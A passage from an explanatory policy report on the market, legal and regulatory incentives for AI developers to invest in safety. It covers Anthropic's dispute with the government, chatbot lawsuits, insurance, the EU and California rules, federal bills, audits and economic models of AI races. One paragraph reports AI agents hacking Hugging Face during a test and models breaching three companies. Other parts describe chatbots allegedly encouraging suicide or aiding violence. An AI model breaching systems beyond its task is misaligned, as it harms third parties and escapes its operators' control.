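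The direct loss was small for Anthropic, which took in about $127 million a day in the second quarter of 2026. The whole $200 million contract was worth less than two days' revenue. The wider order could cost more, because it covers every federal agency, and companies that work for the defence department may avoid a supplier with the label. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide, and that customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

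Within days of the order, Claude's app reached first place among free apps in Apple's American store. The downloads are better evidence of sympathy for Anthropic than of a lasting commercial reward, because they cost nothing and many people may have been curious about an app that was suddenly in the news. Consumers also bring in a limited part of Anthropic's revenue. In 2025, about 83% of it came from usage-based charges, which businesses and software developers mostly pay.

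Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the dispute began, so the dispute did no visible damage. But nobody knows how much Anthropic would have sold without it, so total sales can't show whether it helped or hurt. Anthropic also weakened its promise on dangerous models in the month the dispute began, and customers who admired the refusal might have disliked the new policy. To measure the dispute's effect, a researcher would have to compare customers that depend on defence contracts with similar customers that don't.

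The dispute is also an imperfect test of how much customers value safety. Anthropic had not refused military work, and the Future of Life Institute's expert graders criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school that killed many civilians. Some customers may therefore have thought the dispute was about politics or contract terms and had little bearing on whether Claude was safe.

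### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic described safety less favorably to investors than to customers. According to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company warned in the risk section of its October 2026 filing that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes safety as part of its purpose and as the reason for its unusual legal structure, but does not claim that safety attracts customers.

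The two accounts are less contradictory than they look. A company writes a brochure to win business, but it lists every risk it can think of in a share-sale filing partly to protect itself from lawsuits, so the warnings are not estimates of how much safety has cost. The brochure is also about a model that works properly for its buyer, while the warnings are about political positions and limits on use. Anthropic could be right that a model that works properly earns it money and that the positions and limits lose it some.

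Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down in the filing how much it would give up for safety, to sound more like a normal company. If he is right, its managers apparently expected investors to see costly safety work as a drawback. Investors might accept that work if they thought it prevented expensive failures, but that reason is separate from whether customers will pay for safety.

Anthropic can spend on safety even if neither group likes it. Its founders will jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. As a public benefit corporation, it must also balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects. Its safety spending therefore doesn't prove that safety is profitable, because the founders may be spending on it out of conviction. The structure doesn't guarantee that they will keep doing so. *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises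 as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that, according to experts, the company has wide leeway to decide how it measures its benefit to society.

Anthropic's share price doesn't show how much investors value safety either. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by late November Anthropic was a public company worth about $1 trillion and was losing allies in the safety movement that had helped create it. Investors may value the company highly because of its caution, despite its caution, or without considering it.

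### Do capability and price decide?

The sceptical view is that customers buy the most capable model they can afford, and safety matters only when it makes the model more useful. Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 supports this. Revenue grew 45% to $16.8 billion, after more than doubling the quarter before. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of its Opus model and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, customers reacted to a change in capability within months, although he had no data on why individual customers bought less.

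He also mentions problems with data retention in Fable, Anthropic's most powerful public model. That would be a sign buyers care about data protection. It also suggests a conflict between two kinds of safety, because a developer that keeps customers' conversations for longer can investigate misuse more easily but puts more private data at risk. Business customers have more reason to object to their data being stored than to the misuse.

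Around the same time, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release in June, citing national security, as the Future of Life Institute describes. The company may have lost sales because of the order, rather than because of quality or data. Growth also tends to slow as a company gets larger.

Anthropic argues that it has to build more powerful AI to make AI safer. *Safer AI through more powerful models?* (The Business Times, 2026) calls this a paradox, because more powerful models are also more likely to act in dangerous ways. Commercially, the strategy relies on customers paying for a capable model, with some of the revenue going to safety research that they would not have bought separately. This works only while Anthropic keeps up with its rivals, so the company has a reason to avoid any safety measure that would make it fall behind.

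Buyers don't have to choose between capability and safety in every purchase. nCino's manager described asking about trust and security early on and then being won over by performance. A bank might similarly reject any supplier that fails its security review and choose the most capable of the rest. The review would then work like the certificates that software buyers require, with no reward for exceeding the standard. That would explain why developers advertise their certificates and security but feel free to weaken promises about disasters. This account of business buyers is plausible, but it rests on a few customers' statements and on how developers behave. Purchasing records showing which suppliers a company rejected, and why, would be much better evidence.

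## Do courts, insurers and laws give AI developers a reason to invest in safety?

Customers rarely gain from safeguards that protect strangers, so an AI developer's financial reason to build them has to come mostly from elsewhere. By late 2026 the strongest pressure came from lawsuits by families and state governments over chatbots that had allegedly encouraged people to kill themselves or attack others. Insurers had barely begun to influence developers. The European Union imposed binding safety duties on developers of the most powerful models, while American states mainly required developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

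### The chatbot lawsuits

Megan Garcia filed the first prominent case in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She sued Character.AI, which lets users chat with invented characters. She also sued its two founders and Google, which had rehired them. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of her claims and said she was not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's words as speech. The US Constitution protects speech, so a company that could rely on that protection would face much less risk from lawsuits by injured users.

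Character.AI and Google settled in January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*), so no higher court reviewed the ruling. They also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and did not immediately disclose the terms, according to ABC17 News. Miller (2026), in *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety*, noted that social media companies had chosen to fight similar claims in court. Settling let the two companies avoid the risk of a damaging precedent, but other developers did not learn how much the harm had cost or whether a jury would have blamed the chatbot.

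OpenAI faces many more cases. A San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026 (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Law firms now advertise for such clients, which AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* gives as one reason to expect more lawsuits. If 50 cases cost OpenAI a hypothetical $20 million each, the total would be $1 billion, or about 8% of its 2025 revenue. Avoiding that cost would justify a good deal of work on how ChatGPT responds to suicidal teenagers.

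To win, families generally have to show that the chatbot caused the harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, argue that ChatGPT was a defective product, less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Suicide usually has several causes, so a jury may find it hard to decide how much a chatbot contributed.

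State governments may have an easier task, because a state that sues over misleading claims usually doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. The complaints cite the age rating of OpenAI's app and an unfulfilled pledge to give safety research more of the company's computing power. If the states win, honest developers could benefit, because buyers would have more reason to believe claims about safety. But a developer can also protect itself from such lawsuits by promising less, which requires no engineering work.

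Several cases concern victims who were not using the chatbot. One concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to Stein-Erik Soelberg killing his mother. A federal judge has allowed a separate case about Soelberg's own suicide to proceed alongside it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In another case, a widow says ChatGPT helped a man plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI also argues that the right to free speech protects it, which the widow disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

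If courts accept those defences, liability will do little to prevent external harm. Courts can also order specific precautions. In April 2026 a California judge told OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended until a hearing in May, because his ex-girlfriend said he had used ChatGPT to harass her (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026).

The law is less settled for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic admitted that its models had breached three companies. According to Techdirt, an appeals court ruled that August that federal hacking law treats a person, not an AI agent, as the one who gains access to a computer. It is still unclear whether that person is the user, the developer or someone else.

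### What the companies changed

Both companies announced new safeguards soon after families sued them.

| Company | Lawsuit | What the company did next |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Garcia, October 2024 | Announced crisis-line messages and stricter filters for minors within about a day |
| Character.AI | Two Texas families, December 2024 | Announced a separate model for teenagers within days |
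| OpenAI | Raine, August 2025 | Launched parental controls 34 days later |
| Character.AI | Three more families, September 2025 | Announced in October that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats |

Safeguards take more than a day to design and test, so Character.AI must have been working on its first ones before Garcia sued. On the day the Raines filed their case, OpenAI said that parental controls were coming. The lawsuits may only have brought these announcements forward. The companies also faced pressure from regulators and lawmakers at the same time. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and California passed a law on them in October. Character.AI announced its own restriction on minors the day after senators proposed banning them from such chatbots.

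In August 2025, Meta promised new limits on teenagers' conversations with its AI after Reuters reported that the company's internal rules had allowed romantic chats with children. Meta did this without a lawsuit like Garcia's, so bad publicity and political pressure can be enough to make a developer promise changes. However, much of what the public knew about Character.AI came from the lawsuits against it.

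Character.AI's restriction on under-18s is the best evidence that outside pressure changed a product, because the company gave up users to impose it. Under-18s were less than a tenth of its users, by its chief executive's estimate, but the company had no commercial reason to turn them away unless it expected to lose more by keeping them.

No study has shown whether the changes prevented deaths. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations about mental health. OpenAI ran that test itself and did not count injuries. A year later, the attorneys general still complained that some of OpenAI's safeguards were easy to get around.

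### What insurers cover

Older business policies often did not mention AI, so an insurer might have to pay for a risk it had never priced or inspected. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Several insurers have asked regulators to approve their own exclusions, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) urges governments to approve or reject these requests quickly.

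An insurance exclusion can make a rich developer more careful, because it then has to pay for the harm itself. The exclusion has less effect on a developer with too few assets to pay damages, which would leave many victims unpaid with or without the exclusion. Both developers lose an insurer that might have inspected their work.

A few insurers now sell cover for AI. Since 2025 Armilla has offered a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays if a model performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, ties its cover to a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, which includes tests for problems such as data leaks and harmful output. ElevenLabs, which develops AI voices, bought this cover for its agents in February 2026.

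Insurers set conditions for some AI developers, but these policies mostly concern how one product performs for its customers, who already have a reason to care about that. The leading developers do not publish their insurance contracts, so outsiders can't tell whether any insurer has made them change how they train or release a model.

The amounts insured also look small compared with the possible losses. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Split across 50 lawsuits, $300 million would be $6 million each. It would cover 0.03% of the losses from a $1 trillion catastrophe, and the insurer would have no financial stake in the rest.

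Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, suggest that catastrophe bonds could provide more money. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose their capital if a specified disaster happens. The bonds would help compensate victims, but bondholders are less likely than a specialist insurer to send engineers into a laboratory. Tomei and colleagues also warn that many downstream firms, which build products on another company's model, rely on the same few models. One flaw could therefore lead to claims from all these firms at once.

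### Laws in force

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. Anthropic took in $33.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and 3% of that is about $1 billion. A developer would spend a lot to avoid such a fine if it thought one was likely. But the Commission has little record of enforcing rules against AI developers, and regulators often fine companies far less than the maximum.

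California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the state lets companies design their own precautions because they have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

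The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the embarrassment of a violation would probably matter more than the fine. Because each developer writes its own plan, the law can punish a company that breaks an ambitious promise while leaving alone one that promised little, which gives developers a reason to promise less. The states' lawsuits against OpenAI create the same incentive.

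Ziosi and colleagues see the law partly as a way to gather evidence for later rules. It could do that even if it changes developers' behaviour very little at first.

### Federal bills and a voluntary accord

Congress has not passed a comparable law. By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators were also negotiating a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

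Three bills under consideration in December go further in some respects. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The bills differ mainly in who would test the models and what developers would have to do.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main requirement |
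|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside AI companies | Meet safety standards set by the government |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Get approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Undergo evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If an agent broke into a stranger's computer while doing a harmless job for its user, the victim could claim damages from the developer. This would answer the question the hacking ruling left open and give developers a reason to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers. The Act might not help the widow in Florida, because the gunman intended the attack.

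The draft bill would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve. Hashim and colleagues prefer it to the other two bills but consider the timetable its biggest problem. The government could order an emergency halt almost immediately, while most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. The bill has one Republican supporter.

For now, the federal government relies largely on promises. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord with the White House on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They have since agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by the end of January. But the auditors have no deadline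 for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

The carmakers' 2016 pledge on automatic emergency braking included a test the brakes had to pass, so outsiders could see who had kept the pledge. An AI company, by contrast, could meet December's deadline by hiring an auditor and giving it little access.

### Can audits connect the three?

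An insurer could use a thorough audit to set a premium, a regulator could use it to enforce a standard, and a court could ask whether the developer had ignored its auditor's warnings. Business customers could compare developers' audit results.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. The first level matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly examine particular systems. At the second level, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level, so current audits can't give outsiders full confidence in a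 developer's claims.

Audit results may also go out of date within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to monitor some systems continuously and to withdraw a conclusion when its assumptions no longer hold.

The developer usually pays the auditor and can currently influence what the auditor examines and publishes. TRUSTe's privacy seals showed that a certificate can mean little when the checks are weak. Brundage and colleagues recommend rules against shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and an official body to supervise the auditors. Some of the paper's contributors have an interest in the outcome. Brundage's organisation, AVERI, promotes these audits, and two other contributors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could use audits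 to price its policies.

Lawsuits may discourage thorough audits, because a report that lists a model's weaknesses could help an injured person win in court. Companies' lawyers similarly feared that records of a cyberattack would help its victims. The paper recommends limited legal protection for good-faith auditing, without creating a gap in liability. This will be difficult, because protection that makes developers more open may also make it harder for victims to prove carelessness.

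Tomei and colleagues argue that demand could drive much of this. Companies hesitate to use AI because they can't judge the risks, so a developer that can show its product is reliable should win more business. They value an AI investment as

value = E(X) − λ × σ(X),

where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is how much the return might vary, and λ is how strongly the buyer dislikes that uncertainty. Suppose a bank expects a return of $10 million from an AI system, with a standard deviation of $6 million, and its λ is 0.5. The system is worth $7 million to the bank. If a good audit reduces the standard deviation to $4 million, the value rises to $8 million, so the bank would pay up to $1 million more for the audited system.

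The example also shows the limit of the argument, because the bank counts only its own returns. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that the formula leaves out harm to others unless someone deliberately includes it. They report that AI suppliers, to keep sales up, have offered customers unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover the customers' losses. This gives suppliers a strong reason to prevent those losses, but no reason to prevent harm to other people that no customer has to pay for.

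Tomei and colleagues say they do not claim that market forces alone can adequately protect society. Brundage and colleagues list weak incentives among the main obstacles to auditing, and want governments to require audits and explicit AI insurance from the developers they buy from. A government can be a large enough customer to change what developers do, but it would be buying safety because of a policy decision, much as hospitals bought safer needles because of a law.

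### Why some developers ask for rules

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not set out a detailed law. In an essay that November, Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

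A developer that expected customers to reward a delay could simply delay. Amodei's proposal suggests that he expected customers to buy from a faster rival instead, which fits Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to hold back unsafe models. But he may have expected customers to stay and thought that one company's delay would achieve nothing while its competitors continued. The proposal is weak evidence about whether customers reward reliability or data protection, which they do have reason to pay for.

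David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". As with rules for cars, the cost would burden small companies most. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 20% of revenue at a company with $100 million in sales, but less than 0.1% at Anthropic. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small companies, as California does by applying its strictest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption would not help a company just above the threshold, and it would free a small developer with a dangerous model from those duties.

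A required wait is harder to explain as protection for the leading company, because it would give slower competitors time to catch up. It could still help the leading companies as a group if it kept newcomers from using powerful models to overtake them. Many of the employees own shares that could lose value in a slowdown, which makes their letter more credible, but those shares might gain value if rules reduced competition.

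An established company can also seek a weak law to prevent a stronger one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, accused Anthropic of doing this with a draft bill it had circulated to lawmakers, which leaked in October. In Hashim's view, the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it harder than before to stop the release of a dangerous model. A month later, Amodei published an essay asking for more, including the power to block training. He may have changed his mind, responded to critics, or tried to influence a debate in which stricter rules had become more likely. Lawmakers don't need to know his motive to judge a bill, because its effects depend on what it requires and whom it exempts.

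## What do theory and the other industries predict for AI developers?

AI developers have faced pressure from customers, courts and governments for only a short time, and most of their responses have more than one possible explanation. Economic theory can show how their incentives would work under stated assumptions. Evidence from cars, aviation, medical devices and security products shows which of those assumptions tend to fail.

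### A developer and its business customers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a developer that sells access to an AI model to several competing downstream firms. One example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may lose its good name or pay a penalty, while the developer loses nothing directly. The companies act in this order:

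1. The developer decides how much safety training to pay for.
2. Each agency bargains with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The agencies compete for travellers.

An agency's cost of serving one traveller is

c = a + b / n^β,

where n is the effective amount of safety data behind its chatbot and a is the cost that would remain even with perfect training. The rest, b / n^β, is the penalty for imperfect training. It is larger when accidents are expensive (a high b), and extra data reduce it faster when the model learns easily (a high β).

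If β is 0.5, doubling n divides the penalty by the square root of 2, which cuts it by about 29%. Accident costs of 20 cents per traveller would fall to about 14 cents. Cutting them to 10 cents would take four times the original data, and cutting them to 5 cents would take 16 times. Even an agency that pays for every accident will therefore stop adding data at some point.

The developer's data are less relevant to travel than an agency's own, so they add less to n, but they make the chatbot safer at every agency. Agencies do less when the developer does more, though the total never falls in Tsoy's analysis.

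### Why the agencies do more and the developer may do less

An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its competitors. It counts those customers as a gain, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when a traveller moves from one agency to another. Competition therefore pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit with the developer. In Tsoy's equations, a small cut in an agency's costs is worth more to that agency than to the whole industry by a factor of

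(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ),

where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, is how similar their services are. With five agencies and γ at 0.5, the factor is 2.3. If β is also 0.5 and the developer leaves most of the training to the agencies, each one ends up with about 76% more effective safety data than the industry's joint profit would justify.

With the same numbers, the agencies still invest slightly less than would be best for firms and consumers together, even before counting any harm consumers suffer in accidents. Competition can also work against safety, because with more agencies, each has fewer customers and so gains less from cutting the cost of serving each one.

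The developer has a different problem, because it pays for its safety training before it bargains over fees. By then it has already spent the money, and an agency has no reason to pay the developer the full amount that the training will save the agency. The developer's share of those savings depends on its bargaining power.

Suppose, to simplify, that $10 million of safety work would save a developer's customers $30 million. If the developer can capture only 30% of that saving through higher fees, it would earn $9 million, which is less than the work costs, so it declines. Yet the work would leave the developer and its customers $20 million better off in total. The customers could solve this by jointly offering another $2 million, but each would rather let the others pay, because every customer would get the safer model whether or not they contributed.

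If the same work saved customers $60 million because twice as many firms used the model, the developer would earn $18 million and go ahead. A developer with many customers therefore has a stronger reason to fix errors that affect all of them than to fix errors that affect only a few. Tsoy finds that a developer invests more if it charges a flat subscription than if it charges for each token, because per-token charges discourage customers from using the model. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage-based charges, so it has the weaker incentive to invest.

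Making the developer pay for accidents would not necessarily increase safety spending. If the law only moved an existing cost from the agencies to the developer, the developer would raise its fees to cover it, and safety spending would stay the same. To change that spending, the law would have to make someone pay for harm that nobody pays for now.

The main version of this analysis has only one developer. Tsoy sketches a version with several and expects lower fees but the same safety investment, provided customers find it hard to switch. The analysis leaves out catastrophic risk. It also assumes that more safety training never makes a model less useful, which is reasonable for training that prevents wrong answers about bookings but less so for safeguards that refuse legitimate questions. Nobody has measured b, β or the developer's bargaining power in a real market, so the results show the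 direction of the incentives better than their size.

### Weak rules and careless newcomers

A weak rule can make products less safe, according to *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). The paper models a developer and a downstream firm that share revenue and take turns improving a product's safety. In one example, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. If a rule requires the downstream firm to reach 0.49, the developer can do less because the firm must make up the difference, and the product ends up at 0.49. If the revenue split is fixed at half each, the developer's contribution falls from 0.25 to zero.

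The safety loss in this example is tiny, but it grows as the developer's share of revenue rises. Tsoy finds no such effect and attributes the difference to the earlier work's simpler costs and lack of competition. The timing of the bargaining probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on their shares before the developer starts work, so the developer gets the same share however little it does. In Tsoy's model, they bargain after the developer has done its work, so a developer that has reduced its customers' compliance costs can charge them for the savings.

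Laufer and colleagues also find that suitable minimum standards for both companies can raise safety and each company's profits, because each can then rely on the other to do its part. A developer might therefore ask for regulation out of self-interest, even if the rules don't keep out competitors. A law that covered only the banks and hospitals that use AI would be the most likely to backfire.

Concern for reputation may restrain only established companies. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) assume that an established developer has to meet a stricter safety standard than a newcomer to avoid a scandal, and that doing so worsens its model's performance. The newcomer can therefore match that model with less data. For one range of dataset sizes, the data the newcomer needs grow with the 0.75 power of the established developer's data, so if the established developer's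 dataset grows 16-fold, the newcomer's has to grow only 8-fold. This is good for competition, but public pressure on the leader can also help a less careful rival catch up. Exempting small developers from safety laws could have the same effect.

### The race to be first

A prize for being first may be the strongest reason to neglect large-scale harm, and none of these analyses includes one. *Racing to the precipice*, an early study of such a race, models several teams that try to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on precautions. In this model, adding teams can increase the danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, similarly find that when an industry's resources are split among more firms, more goes into speed and less into safety.

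In theory, firms may also race even when they expect winning to leave them worse off. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument. Suppose a rival is about to release a model with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a second release would leave the chance at 10%, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the second firm's decision. If it would raise the chance to 12%, only the extra two percentage points count against releasing.

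Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, because in their model two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. Both firms race when the danger is low, and may either race or hold back when it is intermediate. When it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and both hold back to protect their own future profits. The disagreement is largely about whether one firm's pause makes the world safer and leads its rival to pause too. If the rival will continue regardless, a firm may keep racing even when the danger is enormous.

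Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much safer another month's delay would have to make the world before a developer accepted it. In simplified notation, this hurdle is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, κ is how strongly a month's lead improves the odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three developers, r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule no developer can get ahead of the others, and the rule takes account of the whole danger, so the hurdle is only 0.25%.

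In this scenario, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates its own engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule would lengthen that to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a published scenario, and Gan chose κ to make the race fit them, so the results illustrate how a prize can multiply the incentive to rush but are not a forecast. Gan also finds that if every developer had to raise safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%, partly because the developers would go faster in response, much as Peltzman expected drivers to do in safer cars.

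The two approaches also give different predictions about the September 2026 White House accord on audits. Gan predicts that it won't slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed. But in Gan's model, each developer chooses one level of effort and keeps to it, so developers can't react to what an audit reveals. Fudenberg and Koh find that holding back is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time. Audits that exposed those capabilities could therefore help even without a speed limit, but only if the developers already had reason to hold back.

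Developers can also wait too long to release instead of racing. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can either release an AI system now or test it first. Each may rush to win customers who will later find it hard to leave. But each may also wait for the other to release first and reveal the dangers, even when earlier release would be better for both. Rushing is more likely when the advantage of being first is large and the two systems have similar flaws.

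*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds some experimental evidence to the theoretical models. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Whether they chose unsafe development depended more on the state of the competition than on the level of risk or their own attitudes to risk. A simple game can't reproduce how a company with lawyers and a board makes decisions, but the result is a reason to doubt that greater danger will automatically make competitors more careful.

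### Five conditions for a market reward

Evidence from the other industries suggests that buyers are most likely to reward safety when five conditions hold. The table gives a rough judgement of whether each one holds, with AI split by type of harm.

| | Can buyers measure safety? | Does the buyer bear the harm? | Can people trace failures? | Can buyers switch? | Are failures frequent enough to learn from? |
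|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Yes, from crash tests | Mostly | Usually | Yes, at the next purchase | Yes |
| Airlines and aircraft | Partly | Passengers do; airlines partly | Usually, after an investigation | Passengers can; airlines hardly | No |
| Medical devices | Partly, from trials | Mostly patients and staff do | Sometimes | Often, but doctors have habits | For needles, yes; for implants, only with good records |
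| Security products | Poorly | Partly | Rarely | Homes can; businesses at a high cost | Yes, but attackers adapt |
| AI: everyday errors | Yes, on their own tasks | Mostly | Often | Usually, for now | Yes |
| AI: misuse against third parties | Partly | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes, but with little reason to | Yes, but the data are poor |
| AI: rare large-scale harm | Hardly | Only a tiny share | Uncertain | Yes, but it would not protect them | No |

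One missing condition can be enough to keep a market from rewarding safety. Safer syringes sold slowly partly because much of the harm fell on hospital staff rather than the hospitals. Buyers of home cameras can't tell which ones are secure. Cars come closest to meeting all five conditions, but car buyers still relied on tests that others paid for. Four industries are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially since governments regulate some of them much more strictly than others.

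Everyday AI errors look most like car safety problems, and a business also has the advantage of being able to test a model on its own work before buying. But Choi and colleagues point out that switching becomes harder once an AI agent has learned a user's habits and other software depends on it. Customers may then tolerate errors that would make them leave today, as CrowdStrike's customers tolerated an outage.

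### Prediction for everyday errors

Developers will probably keep reducing errors that cost their customers money, even if no law requires it. Trout expects fierce competition to bring considerable safety investment for many types of accident. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, a forum post that doubts whether competition will make AI safe enough, accepts that upset customers push developers to fix unreliable models. It quotes a chief executive promising some fixes the same day, a Sunday. If Tsoy is right, we should expect errors that affect many customers to fall faster than errors that affect a few, and downstream firms to do less safety work of their own when the developer does more.

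A researcher could test this prediction by comparing AI models with similar prices, speed and ability, and measuring how often each makes costly mistakes on customers' own tasks. The prediction would be wrong if the more reliable models gained no business over a year or so among customers who knew the error rates and could switch. If those models gained some business but too little to cover the cost of the improvement, customers would be rewarding reliability without giving developers enough reason to invest in it.

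### Prediction for misuse against third parties

Theory and the other industries predict that safeguards protecting strangers will depend much more on lawsuits, rules and publicity than on sales. These safeguards are likely to be strongest where victims can sue successfully, and developers are likely to be quickest to loosen the ones that often get in the way of paying customers. Small developers with little reputation or money to lose are likely to do the least. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals' use of AI for scams and blackmail is well documented, but that there is limited systematic data on how common and severe it is. Careless developers may therefore escape notice.

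Developers sometimes take more safety precautions than their customers ask for. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They may have acted from conviction or from fear of the consequences, and either motive can lead a developer to add safeguards even if customers won't pay for them.

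The prediction would be wrong if buyers regularly paid more for a safeguard that protected only strangers, without lowering the buyers' own legal risk or helping their reputation. If courts ruled that developers are not liable to the victims of users' crimes, and safeguards kept improving just as fast without new rules or scandals, liability would matter less than predicted.

### Prediction for rare large-scale harm

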